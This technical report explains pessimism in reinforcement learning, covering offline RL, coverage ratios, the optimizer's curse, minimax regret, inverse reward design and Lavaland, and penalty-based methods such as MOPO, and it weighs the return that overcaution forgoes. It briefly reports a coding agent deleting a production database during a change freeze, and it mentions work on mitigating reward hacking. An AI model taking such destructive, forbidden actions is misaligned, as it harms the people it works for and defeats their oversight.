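# Pessimism about values and pessimism about dynamics in reinforcement learning, and what overcaution costs

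## Two things an agent can be unsure of

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to maximize a numerical reward. The agent nearly always has incomplete knowledge. It may not know what its actions will lead to. It may also have the wrong goal, because the reward is only its designers' attempt to write down what they want. Researchers have proposed pessimism as an answer to both problems, but in each case the cautious agent gives up reward it might have collected.

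The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the charge of its battery, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait until somebody brings one, or, on a low battery, to go back to base and recharge. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. If the robot searches on a low battery, it keeps running with probability β. Otherwise the battery dies, and somebody has to rescue and recharge it. The *reward* is one point for each can and minus three for a rescue. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

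A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* of a policy is the expected return from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state, if the agent follows the policy from then on.

Suppose that searching brings in two cans per step on average, waiting brings in one, γ is 0.9, and a search on a high battery leaves it high seven times in ten. The policy "search when high, recharge when low" then has a value of 15.7 from the high state and 14.2 from the low one. If a robot on a low battery waits one step before returning to this policy, it gets a can immediately, but the value of waiting is only 13.8. Recharging brings in nothing immediately but has a value of 14.2, because a state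 can be valuable solely for what it leads to.

Compared with recharging, a successful search on a low battery gains the robot 0.58 points. A failed search loses c, the penalty for being rescued, because a rescued robot ends up with a full battery, just as it would after recharging. Searching is therefore better when 0.58β > c(1 − β). If c is 3, β must be above about 0.84, and if β is 0.9, c must be below about 5.2. The right choice depends on both β and c, and the agent can be wrong about either.

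β depends on the battery and the corridors, and the robot could estimate it accurately from enough low-battery searches. The right c depends on how much the office staff mind fetching a stranded robot, which recorded trips don't show. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, make the same distinction: an agent can observe transitions, but except in special settings with simple, measurable criteria it cannot observe the reward function, so someone has to elicit it from the people concerned. If the designer set c to 3 and the staff would have said 30, the reward is misspecified, and gathering more data won't correct it.

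In the phrase "pessimism about values", "values" means what people care about, or the reward function, and not the value function, which is a forecast of future reward. The terms are easy to confuse because pessimism about dynamics usually works by lowering the value function. Clearer names are *objective pessimism*, for choosing the policy that does best under the worst reward function the agent still considers possible, and *coverage pessimism*, for lowering the estimated worth of states and actions that the data cover poorly. "Dynamics" is also a little narrow for the latter, because a log without low-battery searches lacks data on how many cans such searches find as well as how often they drain the battery.

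### Learning from a log

A reinforcement learning agent would ordinarily find β by trial and error, which is harmless in a simulator but much riskier with a patient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as training only on a dataset that an existing *behaviour policy* collected once, without interacting with the environment. The new policy acts only after training is over. Jiang and Xie, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this is useful when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, because nobody can simulate them accurately and early experiments on them can do real damage, but a log of normal operations already exists.

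The simplest way to learn from a log is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. This requires no rewards, and the cloned policy strays little from the recorded behaviour, but it copies bad actions as well as good ones. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider a few expert runs mixed with many random ones. Enough random runs will spoil the cloned policy, whereas a method that uses the rewards can in principle still identify the expert's actions.

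To improve on the log, an agent must judge actions that the behaviour policy seldom took, and whether it can do so depends on *coverage*. Write d^π(s, a) for the discounted share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and d^D(s, a) for the share of the dataset that the same pair makes up. A common measure of how well the data cover π is the largest ratio between them:

C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

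If π spends a tenth of its time on something that makes up a hundredth of the data, the ratio there is 10. If the data never contain it, the ratio is infinite. Suppose the robot's log comes from a careful controller that always recharged on a low battery. Then C_π is infinite for every policy that searches on a low battery, and a second year of data from the same controller would add no information about β.

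*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where a single finite bound on the ratio holds for every policy, from single-policy coverage, where the bound only has to hold for one particular policy, typically a good one. All-policy coverage is hard to achieve. In the board game Go, almost every combination of position and move is reached by some policy, and a dataset spread evenly over all of them would have to be enormous.

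### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A naive agent might fill the gaps with its best guesses and pick the policy with the highest estimated return. Even if each guess is right on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are each worth zero, and the errors in estimating them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

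The proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) requires only that the estimates be unbiased. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. The overestimate of i is its estimate minus its true worth. Replacing the true worth of i with that of j, which is at least as great, cannot increase this difference. Replacing the estimate of i with that of j, which is no higher, cannot increase it either. The result is j's estimate minus its true worth, which averages zero, so the expected overestimate of i is at least zero.

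Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first calculated. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At that spacing, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time.

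So the curse need not mean a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the naive estimate of a decision's outcome is too optimistic, even when the decision is the best available. This defence of the choice is fair when all the estimates are about equally noisy, but it fails when some are far noisier than others, because the highest estimate then tends to belong to an option the data reveal little about. Offline reinforcement learning has this problem. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and that the data leave most policies poorly known. Some bad policies will look excellent by luck, and an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate will pick one of them.

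An accurate model does not rule this out either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in which no assignment could beat a random one. A published method, which fits a model to past data and then scores its own assignments with that model, still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. A model can be accurate on past placements and still err badly on the unusual placements that an optimiser tends to select.

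### Three rules for choosing under uncertainty

An agent that represents its uncertainty still needs a rule for acting on it. If the robot's designer never settled whether the cans on people's desks are rubbish or drinks, there are two possible reward functions. The numbers below are invented returns for three policies under each.

| Policy | Desk cans are rubbish | Desk cans are drinks | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
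|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every surface | 10 | −3 | 3.5 | −3 | 5 |
| Clear the kitchen only | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait for people to bring cans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The *expected value* rule averages each action's outcomes, weighted by their probability, and picks the action with the best average. If the cans have a 50% chance of being drinks, the robot clears every surface. At 60%, it clears only the kitchen. The rule requires these probabilities, and people often have no good way to supply them.

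*Maximin*, the worst-case rule, requires only a list of possibilities. If J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward function r, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions still considered possible, maximin picks the π with the largest minimum of J(π, r) over 𝓡. Under this rule the robot waits, and it would still wait if the drinks hypothesis had one chance in a thousand, as long as that hypothesis remained in the set.

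*Minimax regret* compares each policy with what one could have had. The regret of π under r is the return of the best policy for r minus the return of π:

Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of J(π′, r) − J(π, r)

The rule picks the policy whose largest regret over 𝓡 is smallest. The robot now clears the kitchen, because waiting would forgo 8 points if the cans are rubbish, and that is the largest regret. Regan and Boutilier prefer this rule for uncertain rewards. A policy has regret under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function in 𝓡 is the true one. Regan and Boutilier trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

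All three rules work equally well with a set of possible transitions in place of 𝓡, and most of the earlier worst-case work on Markov decision processes that Regan and Boutilier review dealt with transitions. The set of transitions can come from the data, often through a lower confidence bound, an estimate low enough that the true value probably lies above it, whereas the set of rewards has to come from some account of how designers express what they want and what mistakes they make. Inverse reward design provides such an account by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

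### Catastrophe, overcaution and paralysis

The case for any pessimism rests on irreversible mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle as well as society-scale disasters. This report uses the word in the same sense from here on. Software agents can cause such harm through everyday actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that deleting a record, sending a message or completing a payment can have effects that persist whatever the agent does next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards.

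An agent may make a deletion like that because it misjudges what the command will do, or because it knows what will happen but underestimates how bad the result is. Harm depends partly on what people want. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is inherently a catastrophe, so *Trial without Error* (2017) had to define some, including letting the paddle in Pong drift near the bottom of the screen. An agent with perfect knowledge of Pong's dynamics could not have inferred that this counted as a catastrophe.

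*Overcaution* is giving up return that the agent could have had without the harm it was guarding against. Whether a cautious act is overcautious therefore depends on facts the agent doesn't have. For example, the robot whose log contains no low-battery searches always recharges as a result. Each recharge earns it about 1.2 points more on average than searching if β is 0.5, but about 0.4 points less if β is 0.95, and the robot can't tell from its log which value is correct.

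*Paralysis* is the extreme of overcaution, in which the agent does nothing, only copies what it has seen, or defers every decision to somebody else. Worst-case reasoning easily leads to it. As Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent that can learn only by trying cannot predict whether an untried action will bring paradise or disaster. If it always assumes disaster, it will never try anything. Objective pessimism and coverage pessimism both carry this risk, but they guard against errors from different sources. Which harms does each prevent, and how much return does it forgo?

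## Pessimism about the objective

An agent that plans for the worst reward function its designer might have meant needs a set of candidates. The set can't contain every conceivable reward, because for any policy, some conceivable reward makes it look terrible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) narrows the set by interpreting the written reward in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

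In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tries out rewards on a map of grass and dirt until the robot behaves well. After deployment, the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered and her reward doesn't penalize. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through the lava if that is the shortest way. But on a map without lava, a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour as the one Alice wrote. Her choice therefore gives no evidence about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava, and the robot should treat both rewards as equally likely.

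### The written reward as evidence

The reward for a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states the robot passes through, is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(ξ). The features φ(ξ) might count the grass cells crossed and the steps taken, and the weights w give the points for each. Write w* for the weights Alice intends, w̃ for the weights she wrote, and φ̄(w̃) for the average feature counts that the robot produces on the training map when it plans with w̃. The observation model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to training behaviour that is good by her intended reward:

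P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̄(w̃))

The number β stands for her skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and as β grows she almost always writes one that produces the best available training behaviour. Bayes' rule turns the model round and gives the posterior, the probability of each intended reward given the written one:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w*)

Here Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w*·φ̄(w′)) over every reward w′ that Alice could have written. Without dividing by Z(w*), a candidate that gave all behaviour the same high score would seem well supported.

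Suppose the training map has a short route of 4 steps, 3 of them on grass, and a detour of 8 steps on dirt. Each step subtracts one point. Alice wrote a reward that makes the robot take the detour, but she could have written one that makes it take the short route. If she doesn't mind grass, the short route is worth −4 to her and the detour −8, so with β = 1 the probability that she would write the detour reward is only 0.018. If each grass cell subtracts another 2 points, the short route is worth −10 and the probability is 0.88. A robot that started with even odds between these two cases now gives the grass penalty a probability of 98%. Neither route crosses lava, so a lava penalty would change none of these figures, and the probability the robot gives it stays the same.

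In real problems, Z(w*) cannot be computed exactly because there are too many alternative rewards, and each reward requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either sampling some of the alternatives or replacing the sum over rewards with a sum over trajectories. The second method amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces, then using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from them.

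### From a posterior to a plan

A robot that maximizes expected reward under the posterior plans exactly as it would if it were certain that the average weights were correct. This is because the reward is linear in the weights, so the expected value of w·φ(ξ) is the average weights multiplied by φ(ξ). If a lava cell is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average is zero, and the robot drives across it as if it were harmless.

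A better prior could also keep the robot off the lava, without any pessimism. If unfamiliar terrain is usually dangerous, the prior should make the average weight negative, and a robot that maximizes expected value would then go around the lava. However, the training map provides no data to correct that prior if it is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They do this in two ways. One takes a single minimum for the whole trajectory:

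choose ξ to maximize: min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The other takes a separate minimum at every time step:

choose ξ to maximize: sum over states s in ξ of (min over i of wᵢ·φ(s))

The per-step version is more conservative because the worst-case candidate reward can change from one step to the next. Suppose one candidate gives −4 for moss and +3 for sand, and the other gives +3 for moss and −4 for sand. A path over one cell of each totals −1 under both candidates, so its per-trajectory worst case is −1. The per-step version counts −4 for each cell and scores the path −8, a total that neither candidate gives. If a detour scores −3 under both candidates, the per-trajectory planner takes the path and the per-step planner takes the detour.

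Regan and Boutilier decided against splitting their worst-case problem, minimax regret, into stages. They argue that setting the rewards independently at each stage gives too much power to the adversary, the imagined opponent who picks the worst reward. But the split does make planning easier. The per-step minimum is itself a reward function, so an ordinary planner can use it, whereas the per-trajectory problem is no longer a Markov decision process.

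In both versions, the sample size determines how cautious the robot is. A candidate with a posterior probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of ten and a 63% chance in a sample of a hundred. Once sampled, it is treated by the planner like any other candidate.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

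In the simpler experiments, the robot had indicator features that directly reported the type of terrain. One experiment included an indicator for lava that was never active in training. Another gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, so a robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava to collect the target's reward. The training data can't show which sensor Alice's reward should rely on, and the cautious robot went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target. Inverse reward design reliably avoided the problems caused by following the written reward literally in both experiments.

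In the harder experiments, the robot could not observe the terrain directly. It saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and had no feature for lava. Alice's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she used linear regression to fit this reward directly to the raw numbers, with 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The results nearly matched those with indicators. In the other condition, she trained a classifier to recognize the three terrains and attached the reward to its output. Every method then did worse, including the literal one, because the classifier labeled each cell before the reward was applied and had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target.

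Before the main experiment, the team compared versions of the planner. The largest difference came from taking a minimum at each step instead of one per trajectory, which made the planner much more robust. The team attributed this to the samples representing the posterior only roughly. For each dangerous terrain, the per-step planner needs some sampled reward that penalizes it, whereas the per-trajectory planner needs a single sampled reward that penalizes all of them. If half the samples penalize any given terrain, independently of the others, only one in eight penalizes three unfamiliar terrains together. The per-step planner's extra conservatism partly made up for the rough approximation, so it might help less with a better one.

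Counting lava entries measures the harm prevented, but not the return given up. A robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids potentially good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Neither gold nor lava appears on the training map, so the posterior is equally uncertain about both. The researchers expected the remedy to be using the posterior to ask the designer further questions.

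Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call it overly conservative to avoid a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. A car that meets an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, they argue, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown floor pattern has much less to lose. Their method therefore has an adjustable level of caution. It maximizes

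λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst few per cent of candidates)

where λ runs from 0, the most cautious setting, to 1, which ignores risk. The second term is known as conditional value at risk. It depends on the candidates' probabilities, so a one-in-a-thousand candidate no longer decides everything by itself. In a test problem about ageing machines with uncertain repair costs, the policy for λ = 1 never repaired anything. Lower settings sometimes repaired, and gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the worst 1% of cases.

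### Compared with what?

Worst-case planning also has a logical problem. Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B and has two hypotheses about the reward.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case | Hypothesis 2, plus 10 | New worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Maximin picks B at first. Adding 10 points to both actions under hypothesis 2 still leaves B one point better than A under that hypothesis, but maximin now picks A. Its choice therefore depends on the zero point of the reward function, which is usually arbitrary.

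*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies rules for such choices by the formal conditions they satisfy. Maximin violates one of these conditions here, column linearity. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates it as the requirement that adding a constant to every option's value under one hypothesis should leave the choice unchanged. Expected value satisfies this condition because the constant raises every option's average by the same amount.

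The usual fix is to subtract from each return the return of some fixed reference behaviour under the same hypothesis, so that the added constant cancels. But the choice of reference can then determine which action maximin picks. With A as the reference, A scores 0 under both hypotheses and B scores −5 and +1, so maximin picks A. With B as the reference, B scores 0 under both and A scores +5 and −1, so maximin picks B. The reference action always has a worst case of zero, so maximin picks it unless the other action is better under every hypothesis.

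Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- *The initial state.* All candidates agree that the starting state is worth zero. The robot then tends to stay where it is when they disagree strongly about everything else.
- *The training behaviour.* The zero is the average feature counts φ̄(w̃) from the training map. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have done there.
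- *The other trajectories available.* The planner subtracts log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ from the score under wᵢ. This quantity is high when some trajectories do very well under wᵢ, so the robot looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The training behaviour worked best. The team thinks this is because the maps were similar, so a robot could usually find a route past the lava that resembled a training route. The team expects the right choice to vary from case to case. In a building unlike any in training, a robot might have nothing familiar to reproduce.

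Brown and colleagues give an example in which changing the reference point for returns changes the agent's route, even though its evidence and attitude to risk stay the same. Their grid has white and red cells of unknown cost, and a demonstrator who visits only white cells. The agent starts in a corner for which it has no demonstration. With λ at 0 and returns measured absolutely, it takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may also have a high cost and the longer route crosses more of them. With returns measured relative to the demonstrator's, it avoids red cells. High-cost white cells would lower the demonstrator's return too, so the main remaining risk is that red cells are worse.

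### Minimizing the largest regret

Minimax regret takes the best possible return under each hypothesis as its reference point. In the table, A has regrets of 0 and 1, and B has regrets of 5 and 0, so the rule picks A. Adding 10 doesn't change the choice, because the best return rises by 10 too. The third reference point in Lavaland is a smoothed version of this one, since the logarithm of a sum of exponentials approximates the largest term.

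Ranking actions by their largest regret can reverse the order of two actions when a third is added. Suppose a third action, C, is worth −20 under hypothesis 1 and 20 under hypothesis 2. The largest regrets become 16 for A, 15 for B and 30 for C, so the rule switches from A to B, even though C is the worst choice by this measure. A theorem of Milnor's, which Maskin reports, shows that such problems are hard to avoid. Averaging over the hypotheses with equal weights is the only rule that satisfies column linearity, ignores the labels of the hypotheses, never picks an option that another beats under every hypothesis, and ranks options without regard to what else is available. But this average depends on how the hypotheses are divided up. In the original table it favours A by 7 to 5, but it would favour B if hypothesis 2 were listed as six variants with identical returns.

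Minimax regret also depends on the unit of each reward. If all returns under hypothesis 2 are ten times as large, again with no change in the preferences it implies, A's largest regret is 10 and B's is 5, so the rule picks B. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) fixes both the zero and the unit by requiring every candidate in its set to have the same mean and standard deviation under a given reference policy. This makes the worst cases comparable, but it assumes that the stakes the reference policy encounters are equally high under every candidate.

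Computing a minimax-regret policy is harder than computing a maximin one, which takes only two linear programs. Regan and Boutilier's method alternates between two problems. The first finds the policy that minimizes the maximum regret over a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward and a rival policy. The second finds the pair that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The method stops when no new pair increases the maximum regret.

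In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) speed up the search for the rival policy that produces the largest regret. That policy must be optimal for some candidate reward, so the search can ignore policies that are not. In problems with 64 states, the average number of policies left to consider rose from 2 to about 6,100 as the number of reward dimensions, the separate things about which the designer's wishes are unclear, rose from two to eight. The time needed to find them rose from about a second to 22 hours. Adding states while keeping the reward simple made much less difference.

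In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even one deterministic minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their exact algorithm proves its answers optimal much more often than earlier methods did. They also study agents that learn the true model just before acting but can choose only among policies prepared in advance. In every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. Much of the regret of a single robust policy in these problems came from making it serve models that call for different behavior.

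### Asking the designer

A program can also use regret to choose which questions to ask about the reward. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the program had only an upper and a lower bound for each reward and could query whether a reward was above a threshold. It chose rewards with wide bounds that its current policy or the rival policy would often collect. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 queries on average to find a provably optimal policy, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. Policies chosen by maximin had far more regret under the true reward. By the end, the bounds still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty about the reward did not affect which policy was best.

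*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by asking the designer questions. A finished reward mainly shows which training behaviour the designer thinks best, and very little about how the designer ranks the rest. Suppose Alice, who dislikes stopovers and overnight flights, is writing a reward for a flight-booking assistant. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant already picks a nonstop daytime flight for $7. To find the omission, the program asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would pick an overnight flight for $6 and one that would pick a daytime flight for $8. Neither flight is the best available, but she chooses the second reward, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

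In tests with simulated designers, as few as five small queries of this kind led to lower regret in new environments than the original method. But they don't solve the lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues note that if a feature never occurs in training, no comparison of behaviour there can reveal its weight.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by asking the designer about batches of environments that the agent meets after deployment, while a cautious planner limits the risk. The designer answers each query separately for every environment in the batch. With simulated answers, the program identified the reward after one to six queries and adapted when later batches introduced new features.

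In the experiment, the cautious planner stayed near its starting point while the reward was still uncertain, and it earned much less than a planner that maximized expected reward. The difference disappeared abruptly at about the time the expected-reward planner became optimal. Both planners were scored on the true reward, which includes any penalties the expected-reward planner incurred, so on average caution lost more reward than it saved. However, an average over small grids is a weak guide to settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

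Liampas compared the per-step worst case with another form of caution, which subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. Subtracting the variance once gave the best results, and subtracting 100 times the variance did worse. Liampas warns that a large enough penalty could make an agent prefer a harmful action with a certain outcome to a good one with an uncertain outcome. Suppose one action is worth −5 for certain, and another is worth either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20 even when the variance is subtracted only once, and the agent picks the first action, which is worse under both hypotheses. Maximin would pick the second, because it never prefers an action that is worse under every hypothesis.

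### If the true reward is missing from the set

All these methods need a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they cannot expect inverse reward design to perform well otherwise. Their example is a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue colour values. A weighted sum of these values probably can't express "reach the target, keep off the grass and avoid lava", so no amount of caution in choosing among such sums would produce the right behaviour.

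Mindermann and colleagues tested a similar mistake. They simulated a designer whose true reward depended on interactions between features, but had the program assume it was a weighted sum of the features. The program ended up with little uncertainty about the reward, but had high regret in new environments. Pessimism doesn't help here because the remaining candidate rewards are similar to one another and all wrong.

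Liu and colleagues use a wider set, which includes every reward that has a given correlation with the written one on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the reference policy, provided that the true reward is in this set and the new policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They acknowledge that too broad a set may make the policy overly cautious, and offer a narrower version restricted to weighted sums of known features. In simulated traffic control and pandemic response, the narrower version did best when the worst case involved only the features it had trained with. When the worst case could involve features from the true reward that were missing from training, its advantage shrank, while the broader version's performance fell very little.

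## Pessimism about poorly covered actions

An agent can base its caution about poorly covered actions on a count of how often each action appears in the log. The smaller the count, the further the estimate for that action may be from the truth, so the agent subtracts more from it before comparing its options. This is simpler than planning for the worst reward, which requires a theory of how designers make mistakes.

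### A margin for scarce data

The simplest case is a single choice with no later consequences. Statisticians call it a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a cautious algorithm for it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, N(a) is the number of times the log contains action a, and r̂(a) is the average reward it brought. The agent picks the action with the largest *lower confidence bound*:

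r̂(a) − b(a), where b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted risk that the margin b(a) is too small for at least one action. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of N bounded observations is likely to differ from the true mean. Halving the penalty takes four times as many observations.

In an example adapted from Rashidinejad and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and appears 1,000 times in the log. Ten others each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, and each appears once. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward on its only trial. If so, an agent that picks the action with the highest average will choose such an action and earn 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. With δ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.06 for the first action and 1.74 for each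 of the others. Subtracting it from the averages gives lower bounds of 0.44 for the first action and at most −0.74 for the others, so an agent that picks the highest lower bound chooses the first action.

The same arithmetic shows the drawback of this caution. If one of the ten actions has a true average reward of 0.6, and its average in the log is also 0.6, the agent still won't choose it until the log contains 127 trials of it.

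A multiplier on the penalty moves the agent between two cruder rules. When the multiplier is near zero, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. As it grows without limit, the agent picks the action that appears most often in the log, regardless of reward, and so copies the most common past choice. Proofs are little help in choosing a value in between, because their constants tend to be enormous. When Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the algorithm to choices that depend on the situation, their penalty becomes √(2000 log(2S|A|/δ)/N), where S is the number of situations. With ten situations and the eleven actions above, the log would need about 17,000 trials of an action in a situation before this penalty fell below 1, the full range of the reward. Designers of practical methods tune the multiplier instead.

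### How a late penalty changes an early choice

When a choice has consequences, the worth of an action includes the value of the state it leads to, and that value is itself an estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, handle this with *pessimistic value iteration*, which works backwards from the last step of a task that lasts H steps. At each step h, for every state and action, it computes

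Q̂ₕ(s, a) = (estimated reward + estimated average of V̂ₕ₊₁ at the next state) − Γₕ(s, a)

V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of Q̂ₕ(s, a)

The value after the last step is zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm keeps each Q̂ₕ between zero and the number of steps left. The penalty Γₕ must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the bracket for all states, actions and steps at once, so it covers mistakes about both rewards and transitions. When it is, V̂ₕ never exceeds the learned policy's true value. This holds at the last step, and it carries back to each earlier step because the estimate there uses a later one that is already low enough.

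Suppose a robot first chooses between two doors, both well covered by the log, and then acts once in the room behind. In the left room, one action has an average reward of 0.9 from a handful of trials and a penalty of 0.6, while a well-tried action has an average of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.05. In the right room, a well-tried action has an average of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05. An agent that ignores the penalties goes left, expecting 0.9. The pessimistic agent values the left room at 0.45, the better of 0.3 and 0.45, and the right room at 0.55, so it goes right. Scarce data about one action in the left room has changed the choice of door, even though there is ample data on where each door leads. The effect is limited because the well-tried action keeps the left room's value from falling below 0.45.

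For tasks without a fixed end, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the discounted form, in which the estimate is r̂ − b + γ × (average value of the next state). A penalty t steps ahead lowers the present estimate by its size times γᵗ times the probability of reaching it. Slight uncertainty about each step therefore adds up to a large penalty on a long plan. A penalty of 0.1 at every step totals 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 point if γ is 0.9 and 10 points if γ is 0.99.

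Subtracting Γₕ removes the harm from what Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, the many-step version of the optimizer's curse. This leaves only the uncertainty about the states and actions that the best policy would visit, which no algorithm can remove without more data.

Counts stop being useful when states are joint angles or camera images, since almost no state occurs twice. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features φ(s, a), Jin and colleagues replace the count with

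Γ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the logged pairs. If every pair has a feature of its own, this reduces to β/√(N + 1), which is a count again. In general the penalty is small when many logged pairs have similar features. Agents that can explore use the same quantity with the opposite sign, as a bonus that draws them towards whatever they know least about. An offline agent cannot go and look, so it subtracts.

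### Caution inside a learned model

Neural networks offer no formula for Γ, so practical methods need a substitute. Some of them first learn a model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state and often the reward, and then train a policy on runs simulated in that model. Without a safeguard, the policy will exploit the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, guard against this by lowering the simulated reward:

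r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The term u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model is about what action a leads to in state s. Their derivation starts from an exact result. The return of a policy in the model exceeds its true return by γ times the discounted sum, over the simulated steps, of

G(s, a) = (average of V at the predicted next state) − (average of V at the true next state)

where V is the policy's true value function. The agent doesn't know V. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the size of G with an upper bound, c × u(s, a), in which c is the largest value any state could have and u bounds the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states. With λ = γc, the penalized return never exceeds the true one.

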